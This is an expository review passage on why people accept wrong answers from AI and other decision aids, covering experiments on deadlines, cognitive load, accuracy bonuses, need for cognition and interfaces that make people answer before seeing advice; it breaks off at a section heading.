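Deadlines have had less effect on whether people accept a chatbot's wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, the acceptance rate was 74.6% without a time limit and 72.3% with one, probably because consulting a chatbot also takes time. Looking at a coloured light beside an X-ray takes almost none, so people on a deadline can still rely on the light but have less time to check whether it is right.

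In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues had people solve logic puzzles with different forms of AI assistance. Time pressure changed which forms helped most, and people who tended to overrely on the AI used them differently than other people did. Averaging across all users and forms of assistance can therefore hide opposite effects.

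### Load on the check and load elsewhere

Mental load most clearly increases acceptance of an aid's mistakes when it interferes with checking the aid. People miss more failures when other tasks draw their attention from the instruments, or when the instruments are hard to read. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted more wrong answers when the route was given in words, which they had to trace themselves, than when it was highlighted. In the prescribing experiment, neither interruptions nor longer lists of medicines increased overreliance, and neither makes a particular warning much harder to check. Harder cases can interfere with checking or leave it much the same, and they also reduce people's accuracy without the aid, so they don't isolate the effect of checking effort.

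Deadlines mostly raise overall dependence on the aid. Whether this is overreliance depends on how good the aid is, how well people would do alone in the same time, and whether the advice takes time to use. The effort explanation predicts more dependence, but we would expect the same result if hurried people defer more because they are worse at the task.

The students who missed dangerous medicines are a problem for the view that overload causes automation bias. They had no deadline, the drug reference was easy to open, and they experienced less load than the students who caught the errors. Reducing load, as Lyell and Coiera suggested, could help a pilot with three alarms sounding, who may want to check but be unable to, but it is less likely to help a student who has time to check and sees no reason to.

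## What paying for accuracy does to acceptance of wrong advice

The medical students who followed false warnings had time to check them, but they lost nothing by prescribing wrongly. If people skip checks to save effort, paying them for right answers should make them check more, because a bonus raises the loss from a wrong answer, which is *L* in the formula for when checking is worthwhile.

By the same formula, no bonus is large enough to help someone who can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. Money may make this person look harder at an X-ray they can't read, but they will still accept the aid's wrong answer. If pay has no effect on overreliance, either it didn't make people try harder or trying harder didn't help.

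### What money buys without an adviser

Research on reasoning suggests that trying harder often doesn't help. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi problems that people tend to get wrong. Each student did one kind of problem for no bonus, then another kind for a randomly assigned maximum bonus of either $1.30 or $130. The larger sum was more than a typical student in the sample earned in a month.

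Students spent almost the same time on the problems for $1.30 as for nothing, and about 40% longer for $130. Yet on five of the six tasks they made about as many errors for $130 as for $1.30. The sample was large enough to rule out improvements of more than 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task. Even at $130, a month's income, error rates ranged from 40% to 90%. Sixty-eight people with training in experimental economics had predicted that performance would improve by about 25% at each step up in pay.

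One of the problems shows why extra time might not help. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 8 of them and for 95 of the 990 women without cancer. A woman with a positive mammogram therefore has an 8 in 103 chance of having cancer, or about 7.8%, but people usually give a much higher figure. Someone who doesn't think to count the women without cancer who test positive won't find the right answer by concentrating.

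The larger bonus also did not reduce anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull a person's own estimate towards it. The anchoring task resembles taking advice more than the other tasks Enke and colleagues used.

Incentives did improve students' scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, the set of puzzles that includes the bat and the ball. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) report in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* that the share of right answers rose from about 35% to 48%. They attribute this to most people already knowing how to do the sums. On their account, incentives help people who know the right rule but wouldn't otherwise have applied it. Experts answer correctly without trying hard, and people who don't know the rule only apply the wrong method more carefully.

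To test this kind of account, Lawson and colleagues asked 1,706 people online two sets of questions at least a day apart. The first set tested whether they knew a rule in a plain setting, such as that a car is less likely to be green and have Bluetooth speakers than to be green. The second set required the same rules but also suggested a wrong answer. People who knew a rule did better on the problems that needed it, even after allowing for differences in general ability. Paying for accuracy helped slightly, and the evidence that telling people to think slowly helped was inconclusive.

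Checking an aid's answer can be easier than finding one's own, so these results may understate how much pay can help people who have advice. Anyone who can add can check the answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem, but someone who doesn't know how to solve the mammogram problem can't check an aid's answer of 80%.

### Wrong answers about films

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could leave an answer blank or write "I don't know". The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online because a language model is likely to make up an answer about them. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. Some stronger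 models often got the same questions right, though all three that the researchers tried failed on one of them.

In Study 1a, with 314 people and no money at stake, participants who could ask the AI declined 6% of the questions, compared with 36% for those without access. The AI sometimes failed to reply, so Study 1b used stored answers instead. The gap was wider there, with participants declining 3% of the questions with access and 44% without.

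Studies 2 to 4 added payments for half the participants, who won 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. They learned this once at the start of Study 2, and saw a reminder with every question in Studies 3 and 4. All participants could choose whether to see the AI's answer in Studies 2 and 3, but it appeared automatically in Study 4.

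| Study | AI advice | Declined, no stakes | Declined, stakes | Correct, no stakes | Correct, stakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | none | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| 2 | on request | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| 3 | none | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| 3 | on request | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| 4 | none | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
| 4 | automatic | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

When money was at stake, people asked for advice less often, on average for 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44 in Study 2, and for 4.53 instead of 5.27 in Study 3. They also gave more right answers. But compared with people without AI, they still declined to answer far less often and answered correctly about half as often.

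#### Where the extra right answers came from

People asking the AI for advice less often can't fully explain the extra right answers, because in Study 4 nobody could avoid the advice and the share of right answers still doubled. Some people must have seen the AI's answer and rejected it.

This seems to have been rare without stakes, since people with AI did about as well as they would have by copying every answer. Under the scoring rules, two of the eighteen stored answers were at least partly acceptable, one calling a green turtle green and one describing a white and red uniform as white with blue trim. Copying every answer would therefore have scored between about 6% and 11%, and people with AI and no stakes scored between 7% and 11%. People without AI got more than a quarter of the questions right.

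Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked answers up. If stakes had mainly sent people to a search engine, those without AI should have improved too, and in Studies 3 and 4 they didn't. It seems more likely that stakes made some people trust a memory of the film that they would otherwise have dropped in favour of the AI's answer. (One sentence about Study 4 in the paper places the improvement among people without AI, but the averages show the opposite.)

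Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that "what AI changes is willingness, not capacity". Their results support this only in part. In Studies 3 and 4, the stakes closed only a little over a third of the gap in right answers between people with and without AI. And because the advice was almost always wrong, the experiments can't show whether the stakes made people better at spotting wrong answers or warier of the AI in general, which would have made them do worse with a good adviser.

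#### Why people still didn't decline

In Study 3, people who had both AI and stakes lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions. People without AI lost about 3 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing. The participation fee was 30 pence, so the stakes were not trivial.

The size of the stakes was probably not the problem. When a right answer wins as much as a wrong one loses, anyone who thinks they are more likely to be right than wrong can expect to gain by answering. In Study 2, people with AI and stakes rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, against 37.7 for people without AI. Someone who is 73.5% sure expects to gain 4.7 cents by answering, and would expect to gain $4.70 if the stakes were $10. Raising both amounts together gives this person no reason to decline, unless they dislike risk. At that confidence, declining becomes the better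 choice once the penalty for a wrong answer is about 2.8 times the reward for a right one.

People with AI therefore too rarely declined to answer because they believed the advice, which is hard to explain as saving effort. Leaving a box blank takes less effort than asking for advice, reading it and typing it in, yet in Studies 1 to 3 people did this extra work to give a wrong answer that they were free to withhold. Defenders of the effort explanation could say that participants felt they ought to answer and that copying was the easiest way to do so. This may be true, but it requires a motive other than saving effort.

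Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI would weaken the effect of stakes on declining, but they reported no such interaction. In Study 3, stakes raised declining by about 6 percentage points with AI and 9 without it. Because people with AI started near zero, their rate rose more than fourfold, while the rate among people without AI rose by less than a third. Whether AI changed the effect of stakes therefore depends on whether one compares differences or ratios.

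### Fact-checking for a bonus

People answering film questions have little besides memory to check the advice against. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind team gave paid raters a more realistic job, judging whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. Raters could search the web, and some also had an AI assistant that searched for evidence, quoted it, reasoned about it and gave a verdict. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least sure, of which it judged only 60.5% correctly.

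To test the effect of money, the team offered a bonus equal to a rater's hourly pay for getting at least 80% right over six or more ratings. They offered it to three groups:

- Raters with no assistant were right 68.9% of the time with the bonus and 67.3% without it.
- Raters who saw only the assistant's search results and quotations were right 72.4% of the time with the bonus and 73.3% without it.
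- Raters who saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdict were also no more accurate with the bonus.

None of the differences was significant, although raters spent longer on each sentence when they could earn the bonus. As in Nairobi, paying for accuracy increased the time people spent but improved their accuracy little or not at all.

On sentences that the assistant got wrong, the bonus raised the accuracy of unassisted raters from 61.4% to 67.1%, which was just significant (p = 0.049). Raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict did not catch up with them. Their odds of being right were about 0.46 times those of unassisted raters when no bonus was offered, and about 0.33 times when one was. Shaw and Nave's pay and feedback similarly improved people's answers when they worked alone but did not reduce the harm from the chatbot's wrong answers.

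The bonus was all or nothing, so a rater's chance of earning it depended on how many sentences they rated. Someone with a 70% chance of being right on each sentence would reach 80% accuracy about 42% of the time after six ratings, but only about 11% of the time after 36. The raters with an assistant also worked for the bonus a week later than the raters they were compared with. These flaws make the null result less certain, but they don't obviously explain why the bonus helped unassisted raters on the hardest sentences but didn't help raters who saw a verdict.

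Practice seems to have improved accuracy more than money did. In a later round, when the pool of raters had more experience, unassisted raters were right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3%. Some of this gain may come from weaker raters dropping out, but it still suggests that skill limited raters more than motivation did, as Lawson and colleagues would expect. Experienced raters still did worse when they saw the assistant's full output, including how confident it was, and were right only 70.0% of the time.

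### Paying people to decide alone

An employer could instead pay people directly for doing their own thinking. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a model much like the formula for checking. A person can accept the AI's answer or solve the problem alone. Let P_AI and P_H be the chances that the AI and the person are right, γ the reward for a right answer, β the penalty for a wrong one, and λ the effort of solving. The person should accept when

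P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose a person would be right 70% of the time and the AI is right 60% of the time. If a right answer earns 6 pence and a wrong one costs nothing, solving the problem alone earns 0.6 pence more on average than accepting the AI's answer. If the effort feels as bad as losing 1 pence, the person should accept the AI's answer, although their own would be right more often. If the reward rises to 20 pence, solving alone earns 2 pence more on average, so the person should do that instead. Larger rewards reduce this kind of overreliance but never remove it entirely as long as people dislike the effort.

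Holstein and colleagues therefore add a bonus, θ, which people get only if they solve the problem alone and get it right. When θ equals λ/P_H, the bonus exactly offsets the effort on average, and people should accept the AI's advice only when the AI is at least as likely to be right as they are.

In one experiment, 180 people had five minutes to name the objects in 30 distorted images. Everyone saw the AI's answer and its confidence before choosing whether to accept it or decide alone. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. A second earned 3 pence for each right answer, plus another 3 pence for each one they got right alone. A third also earned 3 pence for each right answer, plus another 6 pence for each one they got right alone, but only when the AI was not confident. The maximum pay was the same for all three groups.

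| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when AI is unsure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted AI's answer, where AI does better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Accepted AI's answer, where people do better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Decided alone, then gave AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy, where people do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

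Both bonuses made participants less likely to accept the AI's answer, but mostly on the images where accepting it was the better choice. Even without a bonus, participants accepted the AI's answer on fewer than a quarter of the images where people do better than the AI, so there was little overreliance to reduce.

Many people who chose to decide alone then gave the AI's answer, and some said they had done so to collect the bonus. The 45.4% figure probably overstates this copying, since people naming a picture on their own will often give the same answer as the AI. Even so, measuring reliance by how often people choose to use the AI may understate it here, because the bonus paid them to choose to decide alone.

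The accuracy gains are less certain than they look. Holstein and colleagues report that the selective bonus raised overall accuracy significantly (t = 5.04), but the difference was only 0.09 standard deviations, which would ordinarily give a t of about 0.5 with 60 people per group. They weighted participants by how precise their data were, and they seem to have counted the weights as extra observations in the test. The fall in acceptance would still be significant after a correction, but the gain in overall accuracy would not.

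### Extra work for rejecting an answer

The experiments described so far varied what people gain by being right. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) also varied how much work it takes to reject the AI's answer. In the study, 2,784 people reviewed greenhouse gas emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Some had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while others only had to mark it. Some participants could also earn a bonus for performance.

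People accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply the correct ones themselves. The bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect, although the team had preregistered the hypothesis that it would make people more accurate.

The first result supports the effort explanation, but the effort saved is in correcting errors rather than looking for them. Reading the table takes the same effort whether or not a correction follows. Extra work comes only after someone finds an error, so a person who knows that a figure is wrong can save effort by saying that it is right. Survey researchers see the same habit in respondents who learn that a "yes" brings more questions. In such cases, accepting a wrong figure doesn't mean that the person missed the error, and training people to spot errors wouldn't help.

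The formula weighs effort against money, so it does not easily explain why people in the same experiment responded to effort but not to money. Beck and colleagues found that people's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than anything else they measured. People sceptical of AI caught more errors, and people who liked automation accepted more of them. The attitudes were measured a week before the task, so participants could not have adjusted their answers to match what they had just done, as some of Shaw and Nave's participants may have.

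### Why pay sometimes works

| Experiment | Reward for accuracy | How a user could find the error | Acceptance of wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, mazes | 50 cents instead of 1 cent per answer | trace the route | fell |
| Shaw and Nave, puzzles | 20 cents per answer and a lottery, with feedback | do a short sum | fell, along with errors made alone |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, films | 10 cents won or lost per answer | remember the film | fell somewhat |
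| Jain and colleagues, fact-checking | an hour's pay for 80% right | search and judge sources | did not fall |
| Beck and colleagues, emission figures | a performance bonus | find the figure in a table | no consistent change |

Larger bonuses didn't consistently work better in these experiments. An hour's pay had less effect than 10 cents, and in Nairobi most errors remained even with a bonus worth a month's income. Size probably matters for whether people try at all, since the Nairobi students spent longer for $130 but not for $1.30. But how the bonus is paid may matter as much. In the maze experiment, each person was offered both rates and could save their effort for the questions that paid 50 cents. The fact-checkers were working towards a total, so no single sentence was worth much.

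Whether people could find the error fits the pattern better. Pay worked best on mazes and short puzzles, where anyone willing to make the effort can see that the answer is wrong. It helped less with film details, which people either remember or don't, and with sentences where the evidence was thin enough to mislead the assistant. Holstein and colleagues cite a similar finding by Ho and colleagues that performance pay improves the quality of online workers' output only on tasks where more effort produces better work.

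Pay should have helped with the emission figures, because the right number was in the table, but it didn't. Reading such tables may be harder for people without training than it looks, or participants may already have been checking as carefully as they would for any bonus of ordinary size. Testing either explanation would require measuring how well people read the tables without the AI's suggestions.

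Feedback may matter most where checking is hard, because it changes what people believe about the aid rather than how hard they check. Only Shaw and Nave combined feedback with payment. In the film experiments, people would have learned from even one or two results that the confident answer on the screen was usually wrong, which a bonus could not teach them. Once their confidence in that answer fell below 50%, the same 10 cents would have given them a reason to say "I don't know".

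## People who enjoy thinking, and interfaces that make people think first

Some people work through problems without a bonus because they enjoy it. If people accept a decision aid's wrong answers to avoid effort, those who enjoy the effort should accept fewer of them. An interface that makes everyone think before taking advice should help the rest accept fewer wrong answers too.

### What the questionnaire measures

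John Cacioppo and Richard Petty published the usual questionnaire for measuring how much people enjoy thinking in *The Need for Cognition* (1982). They chose its items partly by comparing the answers of university staff and assembly-line workers, two groups they expected to differ. People rate how well statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems" describe them. Agreeing with some statements, such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun", lowers the score. The original had 34 items and a common short form has 18, but some researchers who study AI advice use only four or six.

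The score measures how much people say they like thinking hard, not whether they thought hard about a particular answer. It isn't an intelligence test, though Cacioppo and Petty found that high scorers tended to do better on measures of general intelligence. None of the items mentions machines, so the score doesn't directly measure trust in AI. In the formula for when checking is worthwhile, someone who enjoys thinking should have a lower *c*, someone more able a higher *d* and a lower *f*, and someone who trusts AI a lower estimate of *e*.

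If high scorers accept less wrong advice, any of these differences could be the reason, because researchers can't randomly assign how much people enjoy thinking. In their maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues randomly assigned people to see the route highlighted or to get it in words, so only the work of checking differed.

The absence of a correlation is also weak evidence, because a few questions measure a trait only roughly. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.6, meaning that 60% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people, a true correlation of 0.30 with accepting wrong advice will appear as about 0.23, which a small study can easily miss. Shaw and Nave's first experiment had a null result of this kind. High scorers did better when the chatbot was wrong, but they were not reliably less likely to adopt its answer once they had consulted it.

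A better test is to change the interface and compare people who score high and low on enjoyment of thinking. If the effort explanation is right, an interface that makes people think should help low scorers most, because high scorers would already be thinking.

### Answering first, waiting, or asking

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the first main test of cognitive forcing with AI advice. They borrowed the idea from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor's first impression.

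Online participants looked at photographs of meals and, for each one, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it proposed replacing an ingredient that contained little carbohydrate.

The team tried three forcing designs:

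- **Answer first:** people made both choices alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds.
- **Wait:** people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared 30 seconds later.
- **Ask:** the suggestion appeared only if people clicked a button.

Two plain designs showed the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation of how much carbohydrate it saved and how similar the flavour was. One of them also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. Some people had no AI. Each of the 199 people in the analysis used two designs, answering 12 scored questions with each, and the AI was wrong on three of the 12.

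The table shows which ingredient people chose when the AI was wrong. High and low scorers are the two halves of the sample, split at the median score on a four-item need for cognition questionnaire. The figures are adjusted averages, so the rows don't add up to exactly 100%.

| People | Design | Right ingredient | AI's wrong ingredient | Another wrong ingredient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | plain | 8% | 64% | 27% |
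| Everyone | forcing | 27% | 48% | 26% |
| High scorers | plain | 8% | 77% | 16% |
| High scorers | forcing | 29% | 57% | 15% |
| Low scorers | plain | 9% | 50% | 38% |
| Low scorers | forcing | 26% | 37% | 39% |

Interfaces that made people think first cut overreliance from 64% to 48%. People without AI got the ingredient right on 49% of the same questions, so these interfaces recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

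Forcing did not make people more accurate overall. They chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing, 56% with the plain designs and 42% without AI. Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it must have hurt when the AI was right. Based on a rough calculation from the averages, accuracy on the questions the AI got right was about 72% with the plain designs and 67% with forcing. The AI got three-quarters of the questions right, so this five-point loss cancels most of the 19-point gain on the questions it got wrong. In the formula's terms, forcing raised *d*, but it seems to have raised *f* as well.

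#### Who gained

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that interfaces that make people think first mainly benefited people who enjoy thinking. Overreliance fell by 20 points among people who scored high on enjoyment of thinking and by 13 among low scorers, and only the first fall was significant. This doesn't show that the groups differ. The team did not test the difference, and the standard errors suggest that a gap of seven points could easily arise by chance. Both groups got better at finding the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 points.

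The case for a difference is a little better when the replacement answer also has to be correct. By that measure, high scorers went from 2% to 11%, and low scorers from 3% to 6%. The effort explanation would suggest that forcing helps low scorers most, but the experiment gives no sign of this. Perhaps an interface can give people a chance to think, but only those who like thinking make much use of it.

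With the plain designs, high scorers accepted the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time and low scorers only 50%, which is the reverse of what the effort explanation predicts. Low scorers were no better at spotting the mistake, since both groups found the right ingredient less than 10% of the time. Low scorers gave other wrong answers more than twice as often as high scorers did. Some of them may have been clicking through without reading the suggestion, so a low rate of following wrong advice can come from not paying attention as well as from checking the advice.

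#### Whether people disliked it

The team also reported a trade-off, in which people least liked the designs that protected them best, but the averages show this only weakly. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also gave them lower ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system often, but those differences were not significant.

The evidence for the trade-off is mostly correlational, across people and designs. People who did better when the AI was wrong also trusted it less and liked the system less. They may have been annoyed by the interface, but someone who has caught the AI in several mistakes also has a good reason to trust it less.

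High scorers trusted the forcing designs less than the plain ones (3.56 against 3.89) and liked them less (3.44 against 3.75), while low scorers rated the two about the same. So enjoying thinking did not make people like an interface that required it. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, Buçinca says participants disliked the interventions, and another researcher says people usually abandon routine tools that require mental effort, no matter how much the tools would improve their decisions.

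### Questions about the AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on longer work by giving 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, GPT-4o had produced a plan and a draft based on it. The researchers planted a mistake, such as a missing step, in three of the five plans. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered a forcing question, rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted it as overreliance when a participant accepted a faulty plan or draft without noticing the mistake.

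One group had to say what the AI had assumed in choosing a step of its plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group just pressed "Proceed". None of the designs in the meal experiment asked people why a suggestion might be wrong, although Ghosh and colleagues describe it that way. The questions Ghosh and colleagues used are therefore a new kind of forcing.

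They conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most. In their main comparison, people who answered it overrelied less than people who answered the what-if question, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. The test also seems to have counted every answer as if it came from a different person, since the reported effect size matches 285 independent answers and the two groups contained only 95 people. This makes the one significant difference less certain than it looks.

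Their second analysis, which adjusts for repeated answers and personal traits, contradicts the first. The order of the four groups is exactly reversed, so the assumptions group goes from giving the most accurate feedback to giving the least accurate. The tasks with planted mistakes also change from harder to easier. The most likely reason is that the adjusted model predicted wrong answers, while the text describes the results as if it predicted right ones. If so, the assumptions question did beat having no question, at least on overall accuracy.

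The same doubt affects the need for cognition result, which the team measured with six items. They report a marginal positive association with accuracy, but if the model was predicting wrong answers, people who enjoy thinking were marginally *less* accurate. Either way the association was weak, and it can't support the effort explanation until someone settles its direction.

People found the combined questions most helpful for giving feedback, though these did no better than the single ones. The combined questions also felt more demanding than the assumptions question alone. In separate interviews with 12 people, half preferred the assumptions question, and one said the what-if question interrupted their thinking.

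### Talking people out of their own answers

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, everyone answered all 30 questions before they interacted with the adviser. This is close to the answer-first design, but with a far more talkative adviser. No group saw the advice first, so the experiments can't show how much answering first helped, but they do show how much people still over-relied on the adviser after answering first.

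In the second experiment, 128 students got no feedback on their answers after each conversation. Their final conversation was about a question they had been unsure about, and the chatbot persuaded them 89% of the time. The third experiment, with 420 students, made it easier for students to resist. Each student's last question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. A conversation changed the student's answer 42% of the time, and a one-line hint that only stated the wrong answer changed it 17% of the time.

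Feedback made more difference than any characteristic of the students. When students learned the right answer after each conversation, they accepted the final wrong answer 21% of the time if the adviser had been wrong in all four earlier conversations, and 67% of the time if it had always been right. Without feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, which was not a significant difference. In the second experiment, students without feedback noticed that an always-wrong adviser made more mistakes than an always-right one, but they followed both equally.

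Need for cognition was one of ten traits measured by a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. Across the first three experiments, advisers succeeded 3.9 percentage points less often for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition. After correction for testing ten traits, this result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054), but a similar result for changes in confidence was significant (p = 0.009). Two people at opposite ends of the normal range, two standard deviations apart, would differ by about eight points, whereas feedback produced a 46-point gap between good and bad advisers.

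Students completed the questionnaire after the conversations, and having just given up several answers may have made some of them feel less like thinkers. Still, this is the best evidence so far that people who enjoy thinking resist wrong advice, and resisting it here meant following a fluent argument and answering it. Students who rated themselves as more expert in the subject did better on the questions before the conversations but were no harder to persuade.

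### When the AI gives no advice

A system can also make people think by withholding advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that advised on either all or only some of them. The researchers chose at random which decisions got no advice, and told participants that the AI advised selectively. The advice was always appropriate, and participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

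People who considered themselves financial experts accepted more of the AI's advice when it sometimes gave none than when it always advised, while other people tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the burden of repeatedly comparing the AI's recommendations with one's own judgment, which the breaks in advice eased for the self-rated experts. When the AI always advised, those experts accepted less and less of its advice as the session went on.

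Feeling like an expert is a different trait from enjoying thinking, and the experiment's advice was always sound, so nobody could overrely on it. The experiment is still relevant because the burden of considering advice made people reject it. A cognitive miser who has no answer accepts the machine's, but one who already has an answer can save effort by keeping it. Avoiding effort can therefore lead to too much or too little reliance, depending on whether the person already has an answer.

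### What forcing changes

Forcing could reduce overreliance by making people put in effort, by giving them an answer of their own before the advice arrives, or by making the advice less convenient. The meal experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Its three forcing designs did not differ significantly, but only about 47 people used each one, so it could have missed a fairly large difference. The designs also mix the possible causes. A 30-second wait leaves time to think, but it also makes using the AI slower than deciding alone. Similarly, people who never click the button to see the AI's advice can't be following it, however little they think.

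There is little direct evidence that forcing produces effort. People rated the meal task as equally difficult with forcing (2.84) and with the plain designs (2.86), though a single question about difficulty may miss a few extra seconds of thought. The groups in the writing experiment also reported similar mental load. If effort alone protected people, an explanation with a part missing should work better than a complete one, because the reader has to fill in the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on finding the shortest path through a network and on correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more. People high in need for cognition benefited more from the explanations. These results fit better with the idea that people check more when checking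 is easy than with the idea that they benefit from being made to work.

Answering a question before seeing the AI's answer shows people where to look for errors, and this benefit needs no extra effort later. Suppose an AI is wrong 25% of the time, a user working alone is wrong 40% of the time, their mistakes are unrelated, and two wrong answers never match. They will disagree on 55% of questions, and the AI will be wrong on 45% of those. When they agree, both are right, so the user can skip those questions. Checking a question where they disagree is nearly twice as likely to find an AI error as checking one chosen at random. This benefit shrinks when people and the AI tend to make the same mistake, as with the bat-and-ball problem.

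Making people answer before they see the advice may also do little for those who are only guessing. Across the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the chatbot was about as persuasive for wrong answers as for right ones when people had been 50% confident beforehand. When they had been 90% confident, it was about 17 points more persuasive when arguing for the right answer.

An experimenter could separate the three causes by showing everyone the advice after the same 30 seconds. One group would use the time to write down an answer, another would study the problem without writing an answer, and a third would have nothing to look at. If studying the problem helped as much as writing an answer, and more than just waiting, the cause would be thinking. If only the group that wrote answers improved, the cause would be having an answer to compare with the advice and defend. If all three groups improved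 equally over people who saw the advice immediately, the delay alone would be enough. The experimenter would also have to count how often people rejected correct advice, as in tests of payment and load.

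## Wrong advice accepted without load or hurry

Interfaces that make people think first should work well if people accept wrong advice because they haven't thought about it. But some people accept it with time to spare, little else to do and the contrary evidence within reach. That suggests an argument against the effort explanation:

1. If people accept wrong advice only to save the effort of checking, they will reject it when checking takes almost no effort, provided they can recognise the error.
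2. Some people accept wrong advice when checking takes almost no effort.
3. Others check the advice and accept it anyway.
4. So saving effort can't be the only cause.

The proviso matters because looking harder, like payment, doesn't help someone who can't recognise the error. The conclusion that saving effort isn't the only cause is also modest, since it would hold even if saving effort caused nine errors in ten.

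A clean test needs a single task, no deadline, evidence people can access and understand, and a comparison group without the aid. Very few experiments have all of these.

### Soldiers in photographs

The soldier-detection experiments had no deadline. Dzindolet and colleagues showed people about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, and told them that the contrast detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on their group. The researchers also said that missing a soldier and reporting one who wasn't there were equally serious mistakes.

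The team calculated the error rates, 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, from the area under a curve used in signal detection theory. They are not plain percentages of wrong answers, because the method takes account of how people trade one kind of mistake against the other. If we pick one slide with a soldier and one without, both of which the detector got wrong, 0.27 is roughly the chance that a participant leaned further towards "soldier" on the empty slide than on the other. On such slides, someone who guessed would score 0.5, and someone who always copied the detector would score 1.

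Participants mostly resisted the wrong advice. If we treat the figures as ordinary error rates, they are consistent with people copying the detector on about 14% of slides and using their own judgment on the rest, with about 15% of those judgments wrong.

Dzindolet's team take the gap between 0.27 and 0.13 as a sign that people relied on the detector too much. But anyone who uses an aid, however sensibly, will make more mistakes when it is wrong. A fairer benchmark is how well people could do by optimally combining their own impression with the aid's answer. Bartlett and McCarley used benchmarks of this kind in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, where they compared the performance of people using aids that were right 93% of the time with the predictions of seven statistical models. They note that people often do worse with an aid than an ideal combination would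 allow.

More surprisingly, people relied on the detector about equally whether it was right 60% or 90% of the time. Someone who weighs effort against accuracy should follow the better detector more often, and so should someone who only wants to be right. The researchers had given participants the reliability figures early on, and suggest that feedback after every slide might have made a difference.

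These results don't test the argument against the effort explanation, because the pictures had vanished and nobody could check the detector's answers. They don't support the effort explanation either. Answering "present" takes the same effort whether the answer comes from the detector or from memory, so copying the detector saved people only the effort of deciding.

#### Choosing whose answers count

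The same team had people choose whether their own answers or the detector's would decide their reward. Both sets of answers already existed, so neither choice involved extra work. Saving effort was therefore no reason to prefer either, and choosing the more accurate source gave the better chance of a reward. Yet 81% of those who had learned that the detector was far better chose their own answers. In a similar experiment by Moes and others (1999), 67% ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

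The reasons that people wrote down had little to do with effort:

- In one experiment, 23% said they trusted the detector less than themselves.
- Of those who had learned that they and the detector made about equally many errors, 71% said they would not earn more by relying on it. This was true, but it was no reason to prefer their own answers.
- About 17% of people with an automated aid, and 44% of people whose aid was another person, felt that they ought to be paid for their own work.

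Dzindolet and colleagues also suspect that people had an illusion of control when they relied on themselves. All these motives favour a person's own answer, so they can't explain why anyone accepts wrong advice. But they show that people care about things other than effort and accuracy when they decide whether to rely on a machine.

The team's inference that seeing the aid's answer first causes over-reliance is also shaky, because one set of experiments measured mistakes on each slide and the other measured a single choice about payment.

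### Counting the checks

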